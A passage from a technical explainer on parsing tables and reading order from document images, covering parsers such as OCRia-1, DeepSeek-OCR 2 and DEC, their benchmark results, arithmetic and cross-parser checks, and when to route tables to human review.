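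LlamaIndex also developed OCRia-1, an end-to-end parser with 4 billion parameters that Rangapur and colleagues presented in October 2026. They trained it on about 101,000 pages, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that included one for putting table values under the right headers. On the first ParseBench, it scored 0.92 for tables and the next-best of the eight other systems scored 0.89, but this small lead means little because the table measure often penalises harmless differences. On PulseBench-Tab, it scored 0.84 and the next-best system 0.82. It reproduced only about 27% of the tables perfectly (485 of 1,820), though that was the most of any system tested.

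OCRia-1's speed shows why a small model can be attractive for large jobs. On one Nvidia B200 graphics processor, it parsed 10.2 pages per second with 64 requests running at once, or about 860,000 pages a day. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, a page costs about $0.00014 before staff time, roughly a two-hundredth of the price of the top LlamaParse setting. As of October, LlamaIndex planned to make a version available but had not yet done so. Rangapur and colleagues say OCRia-1 is weak on old scans, tables in Arabic, Greek and Korean, and very long tables.

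### How DeepSeek-OCR 2 reorders a page

The parsers above get their reading order from a layout model or from the transcripts they learned from. In DeepSeek-OCR 2, released in January 2026, Wei and colleagues tried to change the order in which the decoder receives the page. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the model works like this:

1. A small network turns the image into 256 visual tokens in raster order.
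2. The model adds 256 learnable queries after them. A query is a vector that the model learns in training and that starts out the same for every page.
3. An encoder adapted from a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, processes the 512 vectors together.
4. The model discards the 256 outputs that belong to the visual tokens. Only the outputs of the queries go to the decoder, which writes the transcript.

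The attention mask in step 3 has two parts. With three visual tokens (v) and three queries (q), it looks like this, where a 1 means that the vector in that row can use the vector in that column:

```
      v1 v2 v3 q1 q2 q3
v1     1  1  1  0  0  0
v2     1  1  1  0  0  0
v3     1  1  1  0  0  0
q1     1  1  1  1  0  0
q2     1  1  1  1  1  0
q3     1  1  1  1  1  1
```

Each visual token can attend to all the others, as in an ordinary vision encoder. Each query can attend to the whole image and to the queries before it.

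Suppose each block of the six-block page had one visual token. The tokens would arrive in the order L1, R1, L2, R2, L3, R3. The first query could draw mainly on L1. The second could take the first into account and move on to L2, and the fourth could jump from L3 to R1. The decoder would then receive the blocks in the order a person would read them.

The model learns by predicting the next token of the transcript, so the queries learn a reading order only as far as it helps the decoder. "Reordering" is a loose term, because each query produces a weighted mix of the image and can combine several places or return to one that an earlier query used. Wei and colleagues matched the number of queries to the number of visual tokens partly so that queries could revisit parts of the image.

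The method may work less well on larger pages. The model adds up to six crops of 768 by 768 pixels, each with 144 tokens, to the view of the whole page, for a maximum of 256 + 6 × 144 = 1,120 tokens. All the crops share one set of 144 queries, which suggests that the encoder handles each crop separately. If so, the queries can't order content across crops. A tall page cut into two columns of three crops has the same layout as the six-block page, and the jump from L3 to R1 would then depend on the coarse view of the whole page and on the decoder.

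### What the reading-order scores show

On OmniDocBench 1.5, the order error fell from 0.085 for the first DeepSeek-OCR to 0.057 for DeepSeek-OCR 2. Wei and colleagues conclude that the new encoder can arrange visual tokens according to the content of the image. The gain depended heavily on the type of document:

| Document type | DeepSeek-OCR | DeepSeek-OCR 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.089 | 0.035 |
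| Colourful textbooks | 0.125 | 0.066 |
| Exam papers | 0.083 | 0.048 |
| Newspapers | 0.217 | 0.176 |
| Magazines | 0.101 | 0.100 |

Magazines and newspapers have some of the most complicated layouts, so reordering should help there if it works as intended. The order error barely changed on magazines and fell by about a fifth on newspapers.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the queries. The new model has a larger encoder, and Wei and colleagues changed the training data, using a 3:1:1 ratio of text, formula and table pages and merging similar layout labels. They consider these data changes too small to matter. But the largest gain on the benchmark was in formulas, from 84.14 to 90.31, and formulas have little to do with page order, so some of the improvement probably comes from a better encoder or better data. A cleaner test would train the same encoder twice, once passing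 on the query outputs and once the visual token outputs.

A parser can also get good reading order without reordering inside the encoder. On the same version of the benchmark, PaddleOCR-VL, MinerU2.5 and dots.ocr all had lower reading-order errors with conventional encoders.

### Why it did badly on hard tables

Xiao and colleagues compared eight parsers on TableParseMap, the collection of difficult tables described earlier. DeepSeek-OCR 2 had the lowest TEDS overall and in every group of tables.

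| Tables | DeepSeek-OCR 2 | MinerU2.5-Pro | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 | 54.36 | 85.03 | 80.78 |
| Neighbouring cells that look almost alike | 36.52 | 86.57 | 76.14 |
| Very large or dense | 32.89 | 86.67 | 92.26 |

The model does well on easier tables, which suggests that reordering doesn't damage tables in general. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* gives it a score of 89.53 on PubTabNet, above MinerU2.5 at 89.07 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 at 84.60. Those tables are also cropped images, so cropping isn't the problem.

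The small number of visual tokens is a more likely cause. If a table with 60 rows and 12 columns fills a page, the six crops supply 864 tokens for its 720 cells, or 1.2 per cell. Many other end-to-end parsers use more than 6,000 tokens on a page, which is over eight per cell. A table image smaller than 768 pixels on both sides gets only 256 tokens, about one for every three cells. So few tokens would blur small differences between neighbouring cells, which is consistent with the low scores on large tables and look-alike cells. Wei and colleagues suspect that the token limit and a shortage of training pages cause the model's weak text recognition on newspapers.

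The explanation is incomplete, though. According to Wei and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro has the same limit of 1,120 tokens and scored 89.15 on the tables in OmniDocBench 1.6, against 83.89 for DeepSeek-OCR 2. No one has tested DeepSeek-OCR 2 on these tables with a larger token budget.

Reordering is also unlikely to help much with tables because any single order of the tokens puts each cell next to at most two others. The decoder still has to connect the 12 in the sales table with both "North" and "2025". The TableParseMap scores are therefore a reason to avoid this model for dense tables, but they are little evidence of whether learned reordering helps with columns of prose.

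### Layout-aware transformers

Another family of models adds layout information to a text model. Microsoft's LayoutLM, from 2020, takes words that an OCR program has found and adds each word's coordinates to its vector. LayoutLMv3 also takes in patches of the page image. These models label words instead of transcribing pages. For example, they mark words on a form as questions or answers and link the ones that belong together, so they suit collections of similar forms with known fields.

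Coordinates show which words are close together, but the next word to read may be far away. Xie, He and Song (2026), in *ROAP*, address this by working out a reading order first and then feeding it into the model's attention. Their ordering method is a version of XY-cut that sets its own threshold for each group of boxes. It cuts along a gap only if the gap is at least

```
minimum gap = α · median box size + β · spread of box sizes
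```

Here α and β are preset constants, and the spread is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). On the six-block page, every block is 70 mm high and 85 mm wide, so the spread is zero. The method tries horizontal cuts first. The gaps between the rows are 10 mm, so if α is at most 10/70, or about 0.14, it cuts there and reads across the columns, as XY-cut does. If α is between 0.14 and about 0.235 (20/85), it rejects the 10 mm gaps, cuts at the 20 mm gap between the columns and gets the order right. Above 0.235 it finds no valid cut, falls back on sorting by line and reads across the columns again. The method normally works on smaller boxes around words or lines, but this example shows that an adaptive threshold still depends on a well-chosen constant.

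Once each word has a place r in the reading order, the model adds a learned bonus or penalty to the attention score between words i and j, based on the difference between their places:

```
score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ + g · B(rᵢ − rⱼ)) / √d
```

The first term is the ordinary attention score. B is a table of learned values for ranges of distance, and g is a learned weight that sets how much the order counts. L3 and R1 are far apart on the page but adjacent in the reading order, so B can help the model connect them. A second component reduces the share of attention that image patches take from the words.

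Xie and colleagues report that ROAP improved both LayoutLMv3 and GeoLayoutLM on FUNSD, a set of scanned forms, and CORD, a set of receipts. These documents have little running text in columns, so the gains don't show how the method would handle a newspaper. ROAP also isn't designed to recover a table's merged cells.

### Order and table structure are separate skills

A parser's reading-order score is a poor predictor of how well it reads tables. *MORE* (2026), a benchmark from July, tests parsers on documents in 149 languages. It scores reading order and tables separately from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

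| Model | Reading order | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| dots.ocr | 97.18 | 39.81 |
| HunyuanOCR | 96.45 | 78.56 |
| Gemini 3 | 95.63 | 81.02 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 95.19 | 61.11 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 94.36 | 61.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 92.53 | 65.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.23 | 68.27 |
| MinerU2.5 | 64.81 | 33.83 |

The model dots.ocr has the best reading order but the second-worst table score, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the second-worst reading order and the third-best table score. The rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

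*MORE* describes this as a trade-off between reading a sequence and reasoning in two dimensions, but HunyuanOCR and Gemini 3 score well on both, so it can be avoided. The table scores are less reliable than the order scores because they come from only 94 tables, compared with 1,072 order annotations. dots.ocr scored 86.78 for tables on OmniDocBench 1.5, which covers only English and Chinese, so unfamiliar languages or a mismatch in output format may have contributed to its low score here.

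All the researchers behind *MORE* work for Tencent, which makes HunyuanOCR, the model with the highest overall score. People made the reference tables by correcting drafts from HunyuanOCR and PaddleOCR-VL, which could favour both models. The text describes HunyuanOCR as having the best table score, but Gemini 3 scores higher in the paper's results.

### Photographed pages

A parser that does well on clean pages may fail on photographs. Real5-OmniDocBench tests this with the pages of OmniDocBench 1.5 in five conditions: scanned, warped, photographed from a screen, unevenly lit and skewed. Zhang and colleagues report that people used handheld phones to take all the images except the scans, and that the correct answers stayed the same. The table shows the overall score on all five conditions and on two of them.

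| Parser | Scanned | Skewed | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 96.41 | 94.46 | 95.24 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 92.66 | 93.19 |
| OvisOCR2 | 93.77 | 90.33 | 92.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.47 | 89.45 | 89.24 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 92.11 | 81.26 | 88.94 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.59 | 61.28 | 73.01 |

Skew lowers MinerU2.5-Pro's score by almost 11 points and DeepSeek-OCR 2's by more than 28, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changes. DeepSeek-OCR 2 scored higher than its predecessor on scans (89.59 against 86.17) but slightly lower across all five conditions together (73.01 against 73.99). Its encoder, which orders the page by content, doesn't seem to have helped it cope with tilted pages. However, the overall score leaves out reading order, so it doesn't measure whether the order survived.

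Staged and end-to-end parsers both rank near the top, so training seems to matter more than design. Skew lowered the older PaddleOCR-VL's score by more than 14 points. Baidu then trained PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 to handle distorted pages, and skew lowered its score by less than 2 points.

General VLMs do better on the recaptured pages of another test, PureDocBench. It contains pages generated from HTML, degraded versions of them, and real recaptures such as phone photographs and photocopies. OvisOCR2 led on the clean pages with 81.55 but fell to 66.56 on the recaptured ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.04 on the clean pages and 71.98 on the recaptured ones. The results of the two tests may differ because Real5 reuses the pages of a public benchmark that developers of small parsers have worked towards for years, while general VLMs have seen a wider range of photographs. No one has tested that explanation.

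This kind of weakness doesn't show up in scores on clean documents. HunyuanOCR-1.5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scored 94.74 and 94.93 on OmniDocBench 1.6, but 77.62 and 84.64 on Wild-OmniDocBench, a set of documents photographed with glare, blur and distorted perspective.

### Making a shortlist

Practical requirements will rule out some parsers before accuracy matters. If documents can't leave an organisation's own computers, it can only use models that it can run itself. Price also matters when there are many pages. At the ParseBench-2 prices, a million pages would cost about $65,000 with Claude Opus 5.5, $28,000 with the top LlamaParse setting and $4,000 with the cheapest one in the table.

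Some users need to trace each extracted value to its place on the page. Staged parsers have the position of every region because they find the regions first, while OCRia-1 gives no positions. For long tables, a parser's output length limit matters as much as its published score, and a table of several thousand cells is a good first test.

Two or three finalists are enough for a trial on the test set described in the previous section. They should include at least one staged parser and one end-to-end parser or general VLM, because a model that reads the whole page may easily parse a table that a layout model misses. If users will submit phone photographs, the test set should include some.

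## Check the result and repair it

The scores described earlier all need a correct answer to compare with, which a newly extracted table doesn't have. A program can still check whether the table forms a valid grid, whether its arithmetic is consistent, and whether it matches the original image. Some of these checks take very little compute and can run on every table. The heavier ones are best kept for tables that fail the lighter checks or matter most.

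### Checks that need only code

The easiest check is whether every row in any parser's output has the same number of grid positions, as OTSL's equal-length rule requires. In the small sales table, this check catches the error if the parser loses all three spans, only the column spans of the year headings, or only the row span of "Region".

The cells in each row have to be counted before any tidying, which can hide a lost span. For example, the software in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) pads or cuts uneven rows to the most common width so that it can combine several readings of a chart. That step would hide a lost span because it makes all the rows the same width.

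A program can also check for two of the errors that Doulcet and colleagues catalogue. If two neighbouring values end up in one cell, as in "48,215 41,906", the row loses a column and fails the width check. If two neighbouring rows collapse into one, every row still has the right width, but each cell in the combined row holds two numbers, which a rule allowing one number per cell catches. Neither rule catches a table with its rows and columns exchanged.

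The next easiest check is whether each column adds up to its total. In the sales table, 10 + 9 = 19, 7 + 6 = 13, 12 + 11 = 23 and 8 + 9 = 17. If the parser reads North's 12 as 13, the column adds up to 24 instead of 23. The check also catches a missing South row and a column that has shifted down by one row, a fault that language models mostly missed in the tests by Dutta and colleagues. It doesn't catch a swap of 2024 and 2025, because every column still adds up to its total.

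Zhou and Snyder (2026), in *TableVision*, explain why, using tables of historical US election returns. They split the gap between a column's sum and its total into three parts:

```
sum of extracted rows − extracted total
    = error in the printed arithmetic
    + error in which rows were included
    + error in reading the digits
```

A wrong heading changes none of the three terms, so the gap stays at zero. The middle term covers cases like an Iowa county where the extraction read every digit correctly but mistook a township's row for a heading, leaving the columns short by exactly that township's votes.

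Zhou and Snyder accept a column only if it adds up exactly and they have other evidence for the total. If the sum fails but a second reader confirms every cell, they release the column with a flag, because the error is probably in the book. They withhold all other columns. Of 2,201 columns from Wisconsin, they accepted 2,042, flagged 118 and withheld 41. Of the 934 accepted sums they could check against official returns, 933 matched.

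A matching sum is much weaker evidence that a column is correct when the OCR is poor. On three badly scanned pages from 1888, open-source OCR programs in their standard settings read no county column correctly. Across all the settings that Zhou and Snyder tried, all 23 columns that passed the sum check were wrong.

Long columns fail more often because they have more places for an error. At Zhou and Snyder's measured rate of 1.1 defects per 1,000 cells, a 30-row column fails about 3% of the time and a 200-row column about 20%. They calculate that the best length for a check is roughly one divided by the square root of the defect rate, or about 30 rows here. A program should therefore test any printed subtotals as well as the grand total.

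Sum checks need some tolerance for rounded figures. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) allows a difference of 0.5% on invoices and skips the check if one of the sum's fields is missing. On a total of 23,000, that tolerance lets through any error up to 115, so whole-number counts should match exactly. A skipped check should be recorded as unchecked, because a parser that drops the Total row would otherwise appear to pass. A program should never change a digit to make a sum work. Zhou and Snyder rule this out because the new value would absorb every other error in the column.

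Totals can expose a wrong heading if the same figure appears elsewhere. If another page gives total sales for 2024 as 19, the table with swapped years fails the check because it gives 23. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used both kinds of check on the budget of Karnataka, an Indian state. Sums within one type of table matched in 1,304 of 1,634 cases (80%), and totals that appeared in two types of table matched in 648 of 677 (96%). These pass rates do not measure the share of cells that were right. Their program lists the page and row of each failure so people can find it.

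### Checks that use the image or a second reading

Rendering the extracted HTML as an image lets a person or a model compare it with the original. A heading that covers one column instead of two is easy to spot this way. The table below shows how this check handles different faults in the sales table.

| Fault | Row widths | Column totals | Rendering beside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spans lost | Fail | Pass | Easy to see |
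| "2024" one column too wide | Pass | Pass | Easy to see |
| 2024 and 2025 swapped | Pass | Pass | Visible to someone who reads the headings |
| "North" and "South" swapped | Pass | Pass | Visible to someone who reads the labels |
| 12 read as 13 | Pass | Fail | Easy to miss |
| South row missing | Pass | Fail | Easy to see |

Comparing the output of two parsers can catch all six errors if the parsers do not make the same mistake. The program should compare each value together with its header path, because comparing only characters would show almost no difference for the swapped years.

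The best figures for this check come from other kinds of extraction. *VERDICT* (2026) tested programs that read diagrams of chemical structures. The number of programs that agreed separated right readings from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.916, where AUROC is the probability that a right reading ranks above a wrong one and 0.5 is chance. One program's own confidence score reached only 0.666. Comparing the pixels of a redrawn molecule with the original worked less well than comparing the molecules. Requiring at least three programs to agree cut the error rate among accepted readings by a factor of 1.8 to 11.8, depending on the collection, and kept 52.5% to 95.0% of the images.

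When the material is difficult, checking whether several methods agree still leaves many cases for people to settle. In *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026), four combinations of OCR model and extraction method, with tie-breaking rules, resolved every field on 254 of 450 images. The other 43.6% went to manual review. Some kinds of field always needed manual review because none of the four combinations read them reliably, so agreement on them would mean little.

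Parsers can also share mistakes when developers train one on another's output, as with OvisOCR2 and MinerU2.5-Pro. Agreement between those two is weaker evidence that the output is correct than agreement between a small parser and a general VLM from another company. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that checks the numbers in scientific papers by having models from Anthropic and OpenAI extract them independently, then doing the arithmetic in Python.

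A program can also ask a model for the position of each value. Jiang and colleagues trained MERIT to cite every value with its row and column, so that software can look up the cell. North's 2025 sales are 12, so the correct citation is row 3 (counting the header rows), column 4, value 12. If the model answers 13 and gives that position, the software finds 12 in the cell and flags the answer.

The lookup can't reveal a wrong heading if the model worked from the faulty text. If the parser swapped the years, the model finds "2025 Sales" above the second column and returns row 3, column 2, value 10, which matches the parsed table. Asking the model for the position from the image alone works better. The model then returns column 4, and the program finds "2024" instead of "2025" above that column in the parsed table.

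This version relies on counting, which models often do badly. In *TABVERSE* (2026), a test on table images, open models retrieved the right row by its number less than 12% of the time and the strongest proprietary models less than 6%. More explicit instructions raised the accuracy of three open models by at most 4.1 percentage points. In earlier tests by Alqurnawi and colleagues, cited cells were also wrong more often than right. Asking for the row label and full column headings avoids the counting, and a program can compare them with the parsed headers. With either version, a mismatch doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason to look at the table.

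### Repairing a table without making it worse

Showing a model the image and its own output and asking for a better version can make the table worse. Kim (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which listed the errors in each table it had written and then rewrote the table, seven times in all. On 476 financial tables, the average TEDS fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 41.6% of the tables getting worse and 23.9% getting better. On 272 tables from OmniDocBench, the average hardly changed.

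Some of that loss may be harmless. In one example, the model turned a section label in the first column into a heading across the full width of the table, which lowers the TEDS score but which a reader might accept. The model's scores for its own tables were not a reliable way to pick the better versions, and no rule based on them beat the first output on both collections. In a separate comparison, Kim told the model to keep the table's structure unless the image clearly showed an error. On the financial tables, this cut the share of tables that lost more than 0.10 in TEDS from 3.6% to 0.8% but did not raise the average score.

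*ParseFixer* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage from bad repairs by leaving most of the output alone. It reparses a table only if a rule detects broken HTML, missing cells or a table that stops early, and it restores the old version if the new one fails a set of checks. In a document parsing competition, this raised the reading-order score of MinerU2.5-Pro from 67.36 to 75.48. The table score stayed at 80.55, and rules that look for broken markup don't detect tables that are well formed but wrong.

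DEC, which Xiao and colleagues published in August 2026 with TableParseMap, their set of difficult tables, looks for those errors by comparing pictures. The name stands for Decompose, Enhance, Correct. DEC improves an existing parser without retraining it, and a general VLM, the controller, chooses the repairs. It works like this:

1. **Decompose.** If the table is very large, the controller splits it at boundaries that don't cut through a row, a cell or a merged heading. The parser reads each piece separately.
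2. **Enhance.** The controller can tint regions such as a header block, trim away whatever surrounds the table, or sharpen a faint image. It can also replace a few look-alike cells with unique markers and restore their contents afterwards. The parser reads the image again after each change.
3. **Correct.** The controller compares the original image with a rendering of the current HTML, lists the differences and rewrites the HTML, up to three times.
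4. **Merge.** If DEC split the table, a program joins the pieces in OTSL and compares the result with the parser's first reading of the whole table.

Two smaller models, each of which sees the original image and a rendering of the HTML, control these steps. The gate answers whether a result is acceptable. It runs on the parser's first output, where a yes ends the process, and again after Enhance, where a yes skips Correct. The ranker gives each result a score s, and DEC accepts a new version only if

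```
s(new) > s(current) + 0.05
```

DEC keeps a new version only if it scores clearly higher than the current one, because small differences in score may be noise. Otherwise it returns to the current version. Suppose the parser drops the spans in the sales table and the ranker scores the result 0.60. If DEC then tints the two header rows, it would keep a new version that scores 0.72 but reject one that scores 0.64.

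Xiao and colleagues tested DEC with three parsers. On 1,977 tables that were hard for at least two of four models, DEC with the larger of two controllers raised TEDS by 1.57 points on average. On TableParseMap, the average gain was 1.89 points overall, 2.62 on tables with structural errors and 5.66 on large tables. The table shows TEDS before and after DEC.

| TableParseMap group | MinerU2.5-Pro | PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | GLM-OCR |
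|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 tables | 85.03 → 86.19 | 81.86 → 83.76 | 79.50 → 82.11 |
| Structural errors | 84.93 → 86.70 | 82.01 → 84.65 | 80.51 → 83.96 |
| Large tables | 86.67 → 92.69 | 82.56 → 87.58 | 78.38 → 84.32 |
| Structure that depends on meaning | 78.12 → 78.35 | 71.68 → 73.58 | 72.48 → 74.60 |
| Text errors | 86.13 → 85.89 | 83.09 → 83.55 | 81.61 → 82.55 |

Large tables improved most, but the controller, Qwen3.5-397B, does almost as well on them by itself, so MinerU2.5-Pro's users could have had nearly the same gain by sending those tables straight to it. On tables whose structure depends on meaning, the best parser improved by only 0.23 points, and its text errors got slightly worse.

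Tests on PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 show that the wrong repair can make results worse. Splitting large tables at fixed places lowered their score from 82.57 to 81.96, while splitting them at places the controller chose raised it to 87.27. Applying every enhancement to every table lowered the score on the 1,977 hard tables from 67.79 to 65.98. When DEC accepted every change, 29.3% of the tables ended up worse than the parser's first output. With the ranker, 12.7% did.

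The gate saves money by sending only some tables through DEC. On a broader pool of 4,556 tables, it sent 43% and kept 97.5% of the gain. Even so, DEC averaged 2.7 controller calls per table across the whole pool.

DEC may handle swapped headings poorly because of how its developers trained its two small models. They labelled a result acceptable if its TEDS was at least 0.95, so the sales table with swapped years, which scores 0.982, would count as acceptable. They trained the ranker on pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.20, about eleven times the 0.018 lost by swapping the years. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this error separately.

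### Guide lines, zooming and prompts

Some repairs change only the image or the question, so anyone can try them with a general VLM. Drawing lines on the table is an appealing repair because many models do badly without them. In *Dr. DocBench* (2026), Kimi scored 49.1 on TEDS for tables with full ruling lines and 21.4 for tables without any. But the two groups contained different tables, so adding lines may not recover the difference.

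Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across pictures and told models to scan them strip by strip. GPT-4o's accuracy at counting objects in flat synthetic scenes rose from 12.0% to 38.8%. On photographs it rose only from 29.8% to 35.7%, and Qwen2.5-VL got slightly worse. Giving the models the instruction without drawing the lines was not enough.

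Printing coordinates inside each cell seems to help models with grids more than drawing gridlines does. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026), Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues added these labels to grid puzzles, and the share that Qwen3.5-27B solved rose from 8.2% to 40.0%. Two weaker models stayed below 1% with every visual aid tested, and the labels sometimes made it harder for a model to recognise the symbols. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), gridlines alone made almost no difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 located filled squares.

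None of these experiments measured table extraction. The closest evidence is DEC's Enhance stage, which includes tinting regions and added 0.53 TEDS points on hard tables when the controller chose the changes. *OpenVisTool* (2026), a recipe for training models to use image tools, recommends drawing a line along the target row or column of a wide table to avoid reading the adjacent one. This is sensible for a single doubtful value, but the gain is unmeasured.

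There is better evidence for enlarging a dense table. *ResVision* (2026) placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip that Qwen3.8 represents with 10 visual tokens. The model counted the shapes correctly in at least 93% of strips with fewer shapes than tokens, and in none with more. A simple classifier could still read the right count from the tokens, so the model failed to use information it had. Narrow columns of similar numbers could cause the same problem. Choosing a better image size for each picture raised four models' average scores across 29 image benchmarks by 0.73 to 2.66 points.

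A close crop of the 12 in the sales table leaves out its labels, "North" and "2025". *ResVision* therefore returns each enlarged crop with the full image, on which a box marks where the crop came from. In a test that asked where a crop belonged, models were right 40% to 48% of the time with the enlarged crop alone, compared with 72% for the combined method. Someone cropping by hand can get a similar effect by keeping the header rows and row labels in every crop.

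Changing the prompt has the weakest record. *Enhancing Table Recognition with Vision LLMs* (2024) found that a longer, step-by-step prompt was only slightly better than a one-line request for HTML. Models may also ignore an instruction about order, as Qwen2.5-VL did with the screenshots. Asking for one row at a time may still help with long tables because a short answer is less likely to stop early, but published tests of this on tables are lacking. Each request should repeat the headers, or the columns can shift between answers.

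### When to send a table to a person

Two repair attempts are a reasonable limit. When DEC rewrote a table's HTML, it finished within two rounds in 84% of cases, and Kim's results show that further rewriting can do damage. After that, a table should go to a person if any of these is true:

- Its rows have different widths, or two parsers still disagree about a heading or a number.
- Its totals fail. If both parsers read the same digits, the printed total may be wrong, and the person should keep the printed values and note the discrepancy.
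- It has merged or layered headers, no second source for its figures, and consequences if it is wrong.
- The image is too poor for a person to read without guessing, in which case the values should stay blank.

A model should not decide for itself when to recheck the original image. Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas asked models questions about figures in research papers and let them open the original image if the text description seemed insufficient. The models opened the image for 58 of the 342 answers and got 56 of those right. They answered the other 284 from the text alone and got 258 right. So 26 of the 28 errors came from wrongly relying on the text.

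The parser's token probabilities can help decide what to review first. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026), the lowest token probability in a field separated right fields from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. When every field on a page had to reach 0.99 to avoid a full review, 2,702 pages passed and 19 of them were wrong. The rule saved little work on owner details, which reached that level on only 0.6% of pages. In a table, the uncertain token could be a `colspan` in the header, so the program would have to check the probabilities of tags as well as digits.

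People should also check a random sample of the tables that pass. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) extracted 13,595 fields from historical directories. A final reviewer corrected 991 of them, and the rest passed by agreement. People then checked 60 of the agreed fields and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or about 600 of the agreed fields.

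Reviewers work faster if they see the cropped table beside its rendering, with the disagreements marked. They should read the headings first, because checks on widths and totals are least likely to reveal errors there. Then they should trace a few values, chosen the same way as for the test set, back to their labels.

Some document authors may cause extraction errors deliberately, because they can gain from a layout that people and machines read differently. Such a page can pass every automatic check, so a person should compare high-stakes values, such as payment amounts, medical doses and contract terms, with the page image before anyone acts on them.
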